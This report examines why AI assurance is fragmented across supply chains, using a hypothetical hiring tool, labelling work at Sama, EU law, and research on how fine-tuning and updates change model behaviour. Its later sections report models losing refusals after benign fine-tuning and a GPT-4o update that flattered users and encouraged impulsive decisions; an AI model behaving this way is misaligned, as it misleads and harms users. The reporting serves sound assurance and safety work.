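# Why AI assurance is fragmented along the supply chain, and how suppliers and deployers could coordinate it

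## What AI assurance is and how AI supply chains divide the work

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system is lawful and safe and does what its makers claim. The term comes from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against a standard or legal requirement, and communicating the findings to whoever has to decide whether to trust the system. Communication is as necessary as measurement because a test report that stays with the team that ran the test gives nobody else a reason to trust the system.

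Assurance takes several forms. An impact assessment is an attempt to foresee a system's effects, for example on equality, privacy or the environment, usually before anyone uses it. Testing measures performance against a requirement fixed in advance, such as a maximum error rate. A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences between groups of people, while a compliance audit checks whether a company follows the law and its own rules. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or person has met an objective standard. Monitoring is testing that continues while the system is in use, when its data and users may have changed. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), matches these and a few other techniques to seven stages in a system's life,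 from scoping to retirement. Live operation is the only stage at which every technique applies.

A company that builds a system for its own use can work through such a list alone. But Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Supply Chains* that most modern AI systems no longer come entirely from one organisation. An AI system's supply chain is the set of organisations whose data, models, software, computing and services make it work. Upstream means nearer to the raw inputs and the model, and downstream means nearer to the people the system affects. A supplier provides a model, dataset, tool or service for someone else's system, and an integrator builds a product out of such components. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The term "deployer" comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops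 a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

### A hiring tool and the five organisations behind it

Suppose a supermarket chain receives thousands of job applications a month and buys a tool that ranks them. The tool is made of parts that are common in real products.

The work starts at a labelling firm, whose staff compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the better one. Some of the answers are summaries of CVs. The firm controls who does this work and under what conditions, and assurance of the finished tool seldom covers either. The firm knows how its staff interpreted their instructions and how often two of them disagreed, but not that anyone will use the resulting model to rank job applicants. It could hand over the instructions, the disagreement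 rates and a sample of disputed pairs.

The labels apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into many products. The developer controls the training and decides when to release a new version. It knows what data it used and how the model scored on broad tests, and it could supply test reports and a model card, a short document on the model's makeup and limits. It has only a vague idea of what any one customer does with the model.

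A cloud host runs the model on its own computers. It controls the hardware and security, and it logs which version of the model processed each request. It can give those logs, and perhaps a security certificate, as evidence, but it has no data for judging whether a ranking is fair.

The integrator turns the model into a product by writing the instructions that tell the model what to look for in an applicant and the formula that converts the model's answers into a score. It knows this design in full. It has also tested the tool on applications from earlier customers, so it can offer accuracy figures and a bias audit. However, those tests did not include the supermarket's applicants, and the underlying model may have changed since.

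Finally, the employer decides which vacancies to use the tool for, how far down the ranking to offer interviews, and whether a manager reads the remaining applications. Only the employer knows who applied, whom it hired and how they performed in the job. It could write an impact assessment and compile monthly figures by sex and age. DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, a British guide to buying and using such tools, covers bias audits, performance tests, risk assessments and model cards, and advises repeating many of these checks from before the purchase through to live operation. Companies that have no contract with the employer hold much of the material needed for these checks.

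Suppose that after six months the supermarket notices that women returning from career breaks almost never reach an interview. The labellers had preferred summaries that described unbroken careers. The model learned this preference, and the integrator's instruction to look for reliability strengthened it. The integrator's bias audit had compared men with women across a set of office jobs and found nothing wrong. Each organisation did its own part defensibly, but none can explain the result alone.

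*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation at the end of a chain may not know of a risk that arose earlier, and all three apply here. A supplier may keep what it knows to itself, probably for commercial confidentiality, as the integrator does with its formula. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk, as with the labelling firm. Or the risk may come from how components interact and appear only in use. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that few record-keeping standards cover the whole chain, so even a willing investigator struggles to find where the failure occurred.

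Asking each supplier for an explanation helps less than one might expect. Hopkins and colleagues studied a chain much like this one, in which one tool reads scanned documents, another extracts the text, a third predicts the candidate's quality and a hiring tool makes the recommendation. The last developer has to explain each recommendation but cannot inspect the models upstream. Each company therefore estimates how much its own output would move if each input moved slightly, and passes the estimate on, and the last company multiplies the estimates together by the chain rule of calculus. Every estimate contains some error. For a chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

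Cᵈ⁻¹e + K(1 + C + … + Cᵈ⁻²)

where e is the error in the explanation from the furthest upstream model, and C and K are constants that depend on the size of the explanations and the noise in them. If C is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations, explanations assembled along the chain drifted further from those computed with full access as the chain grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. A rejected candidate who followed the assembled explanation would have had to change more than was necessary to get a different answer. The simulations used small neural networks and synthetic data, so they give no idea of the size of the effect in a product on sale. The mechanism, however, needs only that each company passes on an approximation.

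The duty to get the result right, meanwhile, tends to fall on the employer. Brookings' *A typology of the machine learning value chain* gives an American example from 2022. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, had some authority to investigate employers that used such models in hiring. It could not directly investigate the vendors, although they were generally agreed to be a significant part of the bias problem.

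### Why the pieces do not join up

*The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) describes AI assurance as disjointed and traces this to two causes, one of which is the state of the methods. Some methods are too general to capture issues particular to AI. When the researcher Henrik Sætra examined Microsoft's sustainability reports, he found very little about specific harms from Microsoft's own AI systems. More specific methods tend to cover one harm each. For example, a company could earn a high score from the Fairwork Foundation, which rates working conditions on online labour platforms, while doing serious environmental damage. A customer who saw only the score would think better of the company than it deserved.

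The other cause is the complexity of the chains. Intel needed more than four years to understand its supply chain of over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries, and Thomas and colleagues expect AI to add further layers. It is often unclear who has the skills, powers and access to measure a given risk. Without a settled standard of good practice, companies facing this uncertainty may decide not to try to measure the risk.

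The argument rests on a review of existing schemes and on illustrations, and the Intel figures concern hardware. Thomas and colleagues also focus mainly on upstream harms to workers, the environment and the people whose data developers take. But their diagnosis seems to apply to other harms too. Auditors already have methods for assessing bias in hiring, yet assurance of the supermarket's tool was still fragmented because different parties controlled the audit, the model and the applicants' records. Better methods would not have fixed that. Of the two causes, the difficulty of coordination looks harder to overcome.

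*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) attributes the difficulty to four features of these chains.

- **Interdependence.** Each organisation relies on things that others do, so a flaw in one component passes into every product that contains it. Nor can anyone assume that a statistical guarantee for a component will hold once someone has combined it with others. The organisation downstream may notice only that the product behaves oddly.
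- **Constant change.** Suppliers update models, alter their terms and withdraw services. The chain can even differ from one use to the next, since the result of one analysis may determine which service receives the data afterwards. Evidence about a chain therefore goes out of date, and so does a map of it.
- **Integration.** Some large companies work across many markets and at several stages of production and distribution. The hiring tool's cloud host might also sell models, and offer discounts to customers who take both, which makes either harder to replace.
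- **Consolidation.** The chains increasingly depend on a few companies, which in 2023 meant chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Smaller customers get a standard contract to take or leave.

Consolidation could make assurance easier, since one good test report from a large supplier would serve thousands of customers. But a supplier with thousands of customers depends little on any one of them, so an integrator that wants more than the published documents has little bargaining power.

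Together these features produce what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation cannot see who is involved or what they do. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those organisations deal with in turn. The supermarket knows its integrator and may have heard of the model developer, but it has no ready way to learn that the labelling firm exists. The horizon also applies downstream, so the model developer cannot list the jobs for which employers use its model to rank people. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on risk assessment, because a sound assessment requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it, and in many chains nobody knows both. Checks on customers' identities and purposes, like those banks carry out, would help suppliers see a step or two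 further. Cobbe and colleagues expect no easy remedy, and their article analyses how chains work but does not measure how far real companies can see.

Their account extends the older "many hands" problem, which is that it is hard to hold any one person responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems, which are usually written by groups and often include components from elsewhere. At that time, a vendor typically put the components together and shipped a finished product, so there was one company to question about it. Suppliers today often run their components as services, which lets them keep control after the sale and go on changing the product while it is in use. The contributors are now separate organisations, some of which have never heard of one another. The usual answers to the many hands problem are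 documentation and internal review within a single company, and these cover only that company's part of the supply chain.

### Seven ways of dividing the work

Supply chains also differ in structure, so no single plan for who checks what will suit them all. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticized the first draft of the EU law on these grounds, because it assumed a straight line from one provider to its users. They distinguished seven supply chain arrangements.

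| Arrangement | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Internal development | One company builds, trains and uses the system |
| Contracting | A contractor builds a custom system, and the client puts it into use |
| Restricted access | A developer sells access to a finished model; clients can only send inputs and receive outputs |
| Software with AI code | A vendor sells the code, and the buyer's data train the model |
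| Learning systems | A vendor sells a product that goes on learning from the buyer's data |
| Fine-tuning | One developer trains a model, and a second obtains the model itself and trains it further |
| Integration | A developer combines several AI systems, often from different companies, in one product |

In the simplest case, a warehouse company builds its own system for allocating tasks to its staff. All the evidence about the system is within the company, whether or not anyone collects it. At the other extreme, software for supervising exams uses separate models to analyse a student's video, sound, text and keystrokes, and each model may come from a different developer.

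However, the number of companies involved is a poor guide to how hard a system is to assure. Some American colleges set tuition prices with software that a vendor supplies as code and that is then trained on the college's records. Only the vendor and the college are involved, but the vendor never sees the data or the resulting model, and the college usually can't read or change the code, so neither can examine the whole system. Fine-tuning also involves two developers, but the second has the model and can test it thoroughly.

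Engler and Renda acknowledge that many businesses fall between their types or combine them. The supermarket's tool is an example, since its integrator has only restricted access to the product's central model. They also leave out data collection and preparation because the draft law placed no duties directly on the companies that do it, so the labelling firm would not appear in their typology.

### How developers see their own part

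The attitudes of the people who build the components matter too. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who develop AI, including employees of eight companies, researchers at three universities and contributors to six open-source projects. They found participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals from other participants. Most interviews lasted about an hour and followed a loose set of topics.

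Participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but almost always saw dealing with it as the job of someone else in the supply chain. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." An engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from open-source parts did not take full responsibility for the framework, which others had written, and expected the client who deployed a service to answer for biased output. Further downstream, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad to have programme managers as a buffer between engineers and users.

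Some of the interviews describe how companies gather evidence. An engineer who had to fill in a privacy questionnaire about a dataset could not answer the questions about secure storage, because IT staff handled that. At another company, a researcher who spoke with customers did not fill in the ethics assessment. It was often left to engineers, though he thought someone with his knowledge of customers might have done it better. In both cases, one person had the form and someone else in the same firm had the relevant knowledge, a problem that can only be worse between firms.

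Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the whole, but they do not treat it as inevitable. One company let people download its software anonymously or register with an email address, and a participant there preferred registration because the team then knew who its users were. Another company cancelled a contract after the press reported what a customer was doing with its framework. Contact with users and fear for a company's reputation both led suppliers to take some responsibility for what happened outside their own firms. A sample of this kind, in which all but one of the participants were men, can show how developers reason but not how common that reasoning is. The interviews also predate ChatGPT and the subsequent rush to build products on general-purpose models.

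When assurance fails somewhere along a chain, the questions are who held the evidence, who had the duty, and what could have got the evidence to whoever had the duty. Evidence includes anything an organisation could have produced from its own records. The supermarket, for example, could have produced figures on career breaks long before it noticed a problem. A duty may come from a statute, a regulator or a contract, and may fall on an organisation that has no means of meeting it. The link between evidence and duty might be a contract clause, a right to test, a record passed along with the component, a legal duty to share information, or an outside assurer with access to both sides. With the hiring tool, the evidence was in five places and the duty fell mainly on the supermarket, whose only link to the rest of the chain was its contract with the integrator.

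## Labour and environmental harms that assurance of finished systems leaves out

Most assurers examine how a system affects its users and the people it assesses. Making the system can also harm people who may never encounter the finished product. In the supermarket's supply chain, the clearest example is the labelling firm's staff.

Data labelling means adding the answers a model should learn to raw data, such as a box around each pedestrian in a street scene or a mark on a passage of violent text. Developers buy much of this work from outsourcing companies. The African Content Moderators Union and Personaldata.io, a Swiss non-profit, mapped part of this trade, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They found that data flowed from 39 African countries to subcontractors mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI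 and Samsung. Only four of the outsourcing firms were in Africa.

Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) trace the suppliers behind OpenAI's ChatGPT in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*. They observe that many companies in such chains treat their suppliers' identities as a strategic secret, and that AI vendors often obscure how much human labour their products need.

### Sama's workers in Kenya

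The best-documented of these chains runs through Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Kenya and Uganda. Sama presented itself as an ethical employer that gave young people from poor neighbourhoods formal jobs in technology. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, dates Sama's first contract with Meta to 2017, with about 1,500 staff on the work. A much smaller team labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI, to train a filter to detect such text. When Sama gave up the OpenAI work in early 2022, most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

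An auditor might test that filter by counting how much harmful text it catches and how much harmless text it blocks by mistake. Identical labels produce an identical filter, whether the people who wrote them earned a living wage and had counselling or had neither. The auditor therefore can't distinguish these conditions by testing the finished system, even with a bias audit. Bad conditions might lower the quality of the labels, since tired people make mistakes, but the auditor would see only an error rate with many possible causes. The relevant evidence is in contracts, payslips, grievance files and workers' own accounts.

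The Fairwork Foundation, which began at the University of Oxford, collects evidence of this kind. It scores companies out of ten, with two points for each of five principles. A company can earn the second point for a principle only after earning the first. Researchers study public documents, question managers and interview workers. Outside reviewers independently score an anonymised summary of the evidence, and the company can then submit more evidence before the score becomes final. A missing point means that Fairwork could not confirm compliance, not necessarily that the company broke the standard.

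Fairwork (2025) gave Sama three points out of ten, down from five in 2023.

| Principle | 2023 | 2025 | Main shortcoming in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | Sama's living-wage calculation left out food for dependants |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | Casual workers lacked the leave and health insurance that others had |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | No permanent contracts, even after years of service |
| Management | 0 | 0 | Workers still reported bullying and feared retaliation |
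| Representation | 0 | 0 | Sama recognised no independent body of workers |

The fall in Sama's score does not show that conditions got worse, and Fairwork found that some had improved. In 2023 Sama earned points partly through promises, but in 2025 Fairwork wanted to see results, and it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier commitments. Even so, Fairwork awarded one of the three remaining points for a policy change. After workers said that correcting tasks and attending meetings could go unpaid, Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count this time, and Fairwork accepted that as sufficient.

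Sama also refused to let Fairwork visit its sites or run a company-wide survey. Fairwork instead found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other contacts and a public call on social media. A group recruited this way can reveal a problem but cannot establish how common it is. Several interviewees described "benching", which means waiting unpaid between contracts for a renewal that may not come. Some said fear of benching kept them from complaining, so an assessor relying only on Sama's grievance records would probably have undercounted the problems.

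A randomised trial gives a more favourable picture of the same jobs. As Vota recounts, the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, while those who received only the training gained nothing measurable after two and a half years. This is compatible with the Fairwork score, because a job can pay better than the alternatives in Nairobi and still fall short of a living wage. Sama's minimum of 30,805 shillings a month (about $238) seems to have done both. An assessor therefore has to state whether a score compares pay with local alternatives or with a living wage.

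Neither study gave warning of the layoffs and liquidation that followed at Sama. In April 2026 Meta ended its contract, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 staff in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November Sama told creditors that it was liquidating and cited lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). None of Fairwork's ten thresholds concerns a supplier's dependence on a single client. The 22 improvements that Sama had made or promised during the latest assessment will lapse with the company.

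Workers can also seek evidence through the courts, but this is slow. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook content for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022, seeking, among other things, an independent human rights audit of the Nairobi office. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but lost in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In February 2026 the court postponed a ruling in two cases brought by former moderators, which delayed the trial (Capital News, 2026). The claims concern content moderation, which Sama stopped doing in 2023, but they test whether workers can hold a client responsible for conditions at its contractor.

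### Minerals and energy

The hardware's own supply chain starts in mines. Thomas and colleagues point out that more than 70% of the world's cobalt mining is in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 40,000 or more of the workers are children. Refining and chip-making add pollution and chemical waste, and training and running models use large amounts of electricity and water. As with labelling, testing the finished model does not reveal any of this.

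Thomas and colleagues offer Intel's four-year search through its suppliers as a warning, and the comparison is fair for minerals. According to Muldoon and colleagues, NVIDIA, which designs most advanced AI chips, obtained just three metals (tantalum, tin and gold) from 259 companies. The comparison is less convincing for labelling. OpenAI and Meta had contracts with Sama, so neither needed a four-year search to find the people doing the work. Those workers were within what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon, and the obstacle was that no one required OpenAI or Meta to look.

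### Which harms the existing tools cover

Thomas and colleagues sort the harms into a grid. The columns are the stages of the chain, with extraction and processing making up development. The rows separate harm to individuals, to people as members of a group, and to society. The table gives some of their examples.

| | Extraction | Processing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | Exploited miners; stolen data | Exploited workers; use of data without consent | Manipulation; physical injury; unfair surveillance |
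| **Collective** | Exploited indigenous groups; loss of community resources | Exploited marginalised groups; loss of group privacy | Discrimination by algorithms; exploited gig workers |
| **Societal** | Loss of biodiversity; depleted resources | Emissions from training; water use; chemical waste | Wider inequality; loss of trust in institutions |

Most assurance work falls in the top right cell. Bias audits extend it one row down, to discrimination against groups. In the processing column, Fairwork covers labour, and several methods estimate the energy use and carbon emissions of computing. In 2024, however, Thomas and colleagues found no agreed way to measure AI's carbon footprint, and much less on water, biodiversity or the mining of rare earths. Human rights impact assessments existed for supply chains with an obvious physical presence, such as mining, and for the effects of algorithms,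 but there was little guidance on the stages in between, such as data labelling.

The bottom row is difficult for another reason. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) argues that societal harm does not reduce to harm to individuals or groups, and that remedies designed for individual or group harm may not suit it. The emissions from training one model can look trivial, and no one person can easily claim harm from them, but the total across all models matters.

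Each tool covers only a few cells, so a good result from one can mislead. For example, a company can earn a high Fairwork score while damaging the environment. Thomas and colleagues add that fixing one harm can make another worse. A developer that switches its training to renewable energy will probably depend to some extent on lithium-ion batteries, which contain cobalt, so the switch could increase demand for cobalt from mines that exploit their workers. An energy audit would record an improvement but miss this harm, which falls in the mining column.

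### Whether these harms belong in AI assurance

Thomas and colleagues want AI assurance to sit within the wider assurance of digital supply chains and borrow its methods, with additions where AI makes a harm worse or creates a new one. They accept that makers of laptops and search engines rely on the same mines and the same kinds of outsourced labour, and that a given batch of cobalt might end up in any of their products. But they reject the objection that these harms are therefore not particular to AI and that supply chain assurance, though important, should be kept separate from AI assurance.

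The objection is strong for minerals. Muldoon and colleagues cite an estimate that chips for training AI in data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips, though the share was growing. An AI auditor who investigated a cobalt mine would therefore mostly duplicate work that the electronics industry ought to do anyway. The objection is weak for labelling, because workers produce labels in order to train models, and if AI assurers ignore those workers' conditions, laptop auditors will not examine them either. The electricity used in a training run can also be attributed to a particular model.

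The reply is also incomplete, because it shows that the two kinds of assurance should connect but not who should connect them or who should pay. A workable division might be for AI developers to gather evidence on labelling and the energy used in training themselves, and to attach existing evidence on minerals from their hardware suppliers.

### Three proposed remedies

Thomas and colleagues recommend that companies carry out a sustainability impact assessment before development. It would combine three established methods: human rights assessment, environmental assessment with its rules on public disclosure and participation, and social assessment, which involves the affected communities. The European Commission already uses such combined assessments for major trade agreements. Before work began on a labelling contract, the developer would have to name the supplier, consult workers about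 the likely harms and plan how to reduce them. The weakness is that companies would assess themselves. Thomas and colleagues warn of box-ticking, call for oversight that regulators can enforce, and cite Facebook's human rights assessment of its algorithm in Myanmar as a failure.

Another proposal is for large companies to report regularly on AI in the environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports they already publish. Henrik Sætra's protocol has three scopes: a company's own activities, its supply chain, and the broader upstream and downstream effects of its AI. Investors could then compare companies and put pressure on the worst. But ESG investors traditionally consider only what affects financial returns, and cheap labelling may increase returns, so Thomas and colleagues want reports to cover a company's effects on society as well.

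The EU has since cut back the reporting law on which such a scheme could have built. Under amendments adopted in February 2026, only companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover must report, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* explains that the amendments also limit what these companies may ask of suppliers with fewer than 1,000 employees, which would protect a small labelling firm from many questions. According to Mondaq, the EU has also dropped sector-specific standards, where AI indicators would have fit naturally. Outside auditors will still give only "limited" assurance of the reports, which means stating only that they found nothing to suggest a serious error.

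Labour certification is more developed. Fairwork scores companies that supply data work and now also offers certification to companies that buy it. The process starts with mapping the supply chain and interviewing workers, followed by a plan, changes to contracts and purchasing, and monitoring. Fairwork estimates that this takes six to twelve months, with follow-up audits one to two years later. Including buyers makes sense because a supplier on a tight contract can't raise wages much by itself, and only the buyer can promise longer notice before ending the contract.

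A company earns the "Onboard" badge during the initial assessment and the "Endorsed" badge only after follow-up audits confirm sustained improvement, so the "Onboard" badge shows customers only that the work has begun. Fairwork also offers confidential assessments, which may encourage companies to be frank but leave others in the supply chain without results to read. The scheme is voluntary, so the buyers with the most to hide can decline to take part. Fairwork has scored a few other labelling companies, including Appen and Humans in the Loop, and in its *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) it assessed Tinkogroup, an Estonian firm whose remote workers are mainly in Ukraine.

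### What remains of the EU's due diligence law

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to a binding duty. It requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to act on what they find. The February 2026 amendments also narrowed this law, which originally applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The law firm Eubelius gives the new thresholds as 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, however many people they employ. Member states have until July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies must comply by July 2029.

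The directive still covers Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which include several of the largest buyers of labelled data, because their EU sales are far above the directive's threshold. Whether it covers OpenAI or Anthropic will depend on their EU sales when it starts to apply. Many AI companies fall outside it. A European developer with 1,000 staff is exempt, for example, however many products contain its model. Sama would have been much too small to be covered, but a covered client such as Meta would have had to examine conditions there as part of its own duty.

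Enforcement has become weaker. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Parliament. EUbusiness reports that the amendments removed the original directive's common EU rules on when victims could sue, along with its requirement that national courts apply those rules even where foreign law otherwise governed the claim. A labeller in Nairobi who wanted to sue a client in Europe would now depend on the ordinary law of whichever country heard the case, and that law might well require the court to apply Kenyan rules.

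## General-purpose models that change after they have been tested

Developers of general-purpose models publish test results, and integrators rely on them because repeating the tests would be slow and expensive. But each result describes only one version of a model under the conditions of one test. By the time the supermarket's hiring tool ranks an applicant, the integrator may have trained the model further on old applications, and the developer may have replaced it with a newer version. The integrator has also added instructions, filters and other software that the developer never saw. Any of these can change the behaviour that the developer measured.

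### Fine-tuning by a customer

Companies fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of a particular job. A medical software company, for example, might use clinical questions and answers. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and adjust them. Others keep the weights, train the model on examples the customer uploads, and sell access to the result. Either way, fine-tuning changes the weights, and the model's safety behaviour depends on them. The safety behaviour that researchers measure most often is refusing requests for harmful help.

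*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that ordinary customisation can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 on popular datasets of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the developers' own policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness. Both models had become less safe. The researchers suggested that the new training may partly overwrite the old, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. They imagined a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for secondary school pupils and trusts the developer's safety work, unaware that fine-tuning has weakened it.

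Later research found less consistent effects. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models and versions fine-tuned within the study for comparison. Harmless fine-tuning often produced large changes in measured safety, and many models improved on one safety test but got worse on another. An integrator therefore can't estimate a fine-tuned model's safety by subtracting a standard amount from the developer's score.

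Adapting a general-purpose model for medicine can make it less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger, so small size does not explain the loss. Both medical models scored below 4 by the third turn of a conversation, which suggests that a test with one question per conversation would have missed part of the problem. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the medical model families Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their base models, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. Training on clinical questions rewards a model for answering, which may be why most of these models became worse at refusing. UltraMedical's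 results suggest that a careful company can avoid this.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the subject matter isn't sensitive. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned small open models on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages about bookings. On a standard set of harmful requests, the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10%. The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal information. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected.

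The effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on the base model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) examined cheaper fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters, and found no consistent overall effect on safety. But Google's Gemma got worse in all 11 hazard categories, while Meta's Llama changed least. An integrator choosing between two models with equally good published scores cannot tell from those scores alone which model will keep its score after customisation.

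Measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's safety is difficult. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly even with seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A single before-and-after comparison may therefore show a difference that is only noise, or hide a real one. The effect can also depend on language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned with harmless data in nine languages. In some combinations of training language and test language, the models complied with harmful requests four times as often as before. These changes did not track general ability, so a company that checked only whether its product still did its job well would have had no warning. Testing only in English would also have been insufficient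 for a product with users in other languages.

All this suggests that the company that fine-tuned the model should repeat the tests, whether or not its changes are large enough to make it a provider under the EU AI Act. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing lost safety behaviour, calls this company the party best placed to measure the loss. It has the new model, knows which examples were used to fine-tune it and can find out who will use it. But Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-intentioned companies do not realise they are deploying a less safe model, so they may see no reason to test for the loss. The policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) urges policymakers to focus more on downstream use and information sharing than on whether a model's weights are open or closed.

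### Updates behind the same name

Even if an integrator never fine-tunes a model, the developer can change it without renaming it. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

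A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that the update had passed.

| Check before release | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on sessions | Whether the model felt right to experienced staff | Some thought its behaviour slightly off |
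| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Research on related problems was under way but was not yet part of the pre-release checks. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against good figures, and it gave the figures more weight. The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

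The cause was a combination of changes OpenAI had made to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately had not predicted how the combined model would behave, even though OpenAI owned every part and also tested the combined model before release.

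People outside OpenAI had much less information. OpenAI had expected the update's effects to be subtle and did not actively announce it. It later admitted that its release notes had not given enough detail about the changes. An employer whose staff used ChatGPT for advice on personnel matters would have had to notice the difference in the answers. Any test results from March would have been for a model its staff no longer used, and would have become roughly valid again when OpenAI reversed the update a few days later.

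OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to let volunteers sometimes try a model before release, to announce even subtle updates, and to explain their known limitations. Of these changes, announcing updates would help downstream companies most, because they would know when to test again. OpenAI made these promises within days of the failure, and only its later releases could show whether it kept them.

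OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it controlled both the model and the product. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a downstream company often cannot do this. When different organisations control the parts of a system, a change upstream can break a product in ways that the downstream company can fix only by changing supplier. Customers can partly address this problem by requesting a fixed, dated version of the model. Qi and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so all their results for it describe the same model. An integrator that does the same and records which version its product uses can rely on its tests for as long as the developer keeps that version available.

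### Prompts, filters, data and tools

Even a model with fixed weights behaves differently inside a product. The integrator writes a system prompt, adds filters to block bad requests or answers, supplies documents for the model to consult, and may let it use tools such as email or a database. Each part may come with a test report from its own supplier, but multiplying the results together may not give a reliable result for the whole product.

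Suppose a developer finds that its model gives a harmful output on 1% of requests, and another supplier finds that its filter misses 10% of harmful outputs. If the failures are independent, harm reaches the user on 1% × 10% = 0.1% of requests. Independence here means that the filter misses this model's harmful outputs as often as it missed those in its supplier's test. Neither supplier has checked this. The correct calculation is

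P(harm reaches the user) = P(model's output is harmful) × P(filter misses it, given that it is a harmful output from this model)

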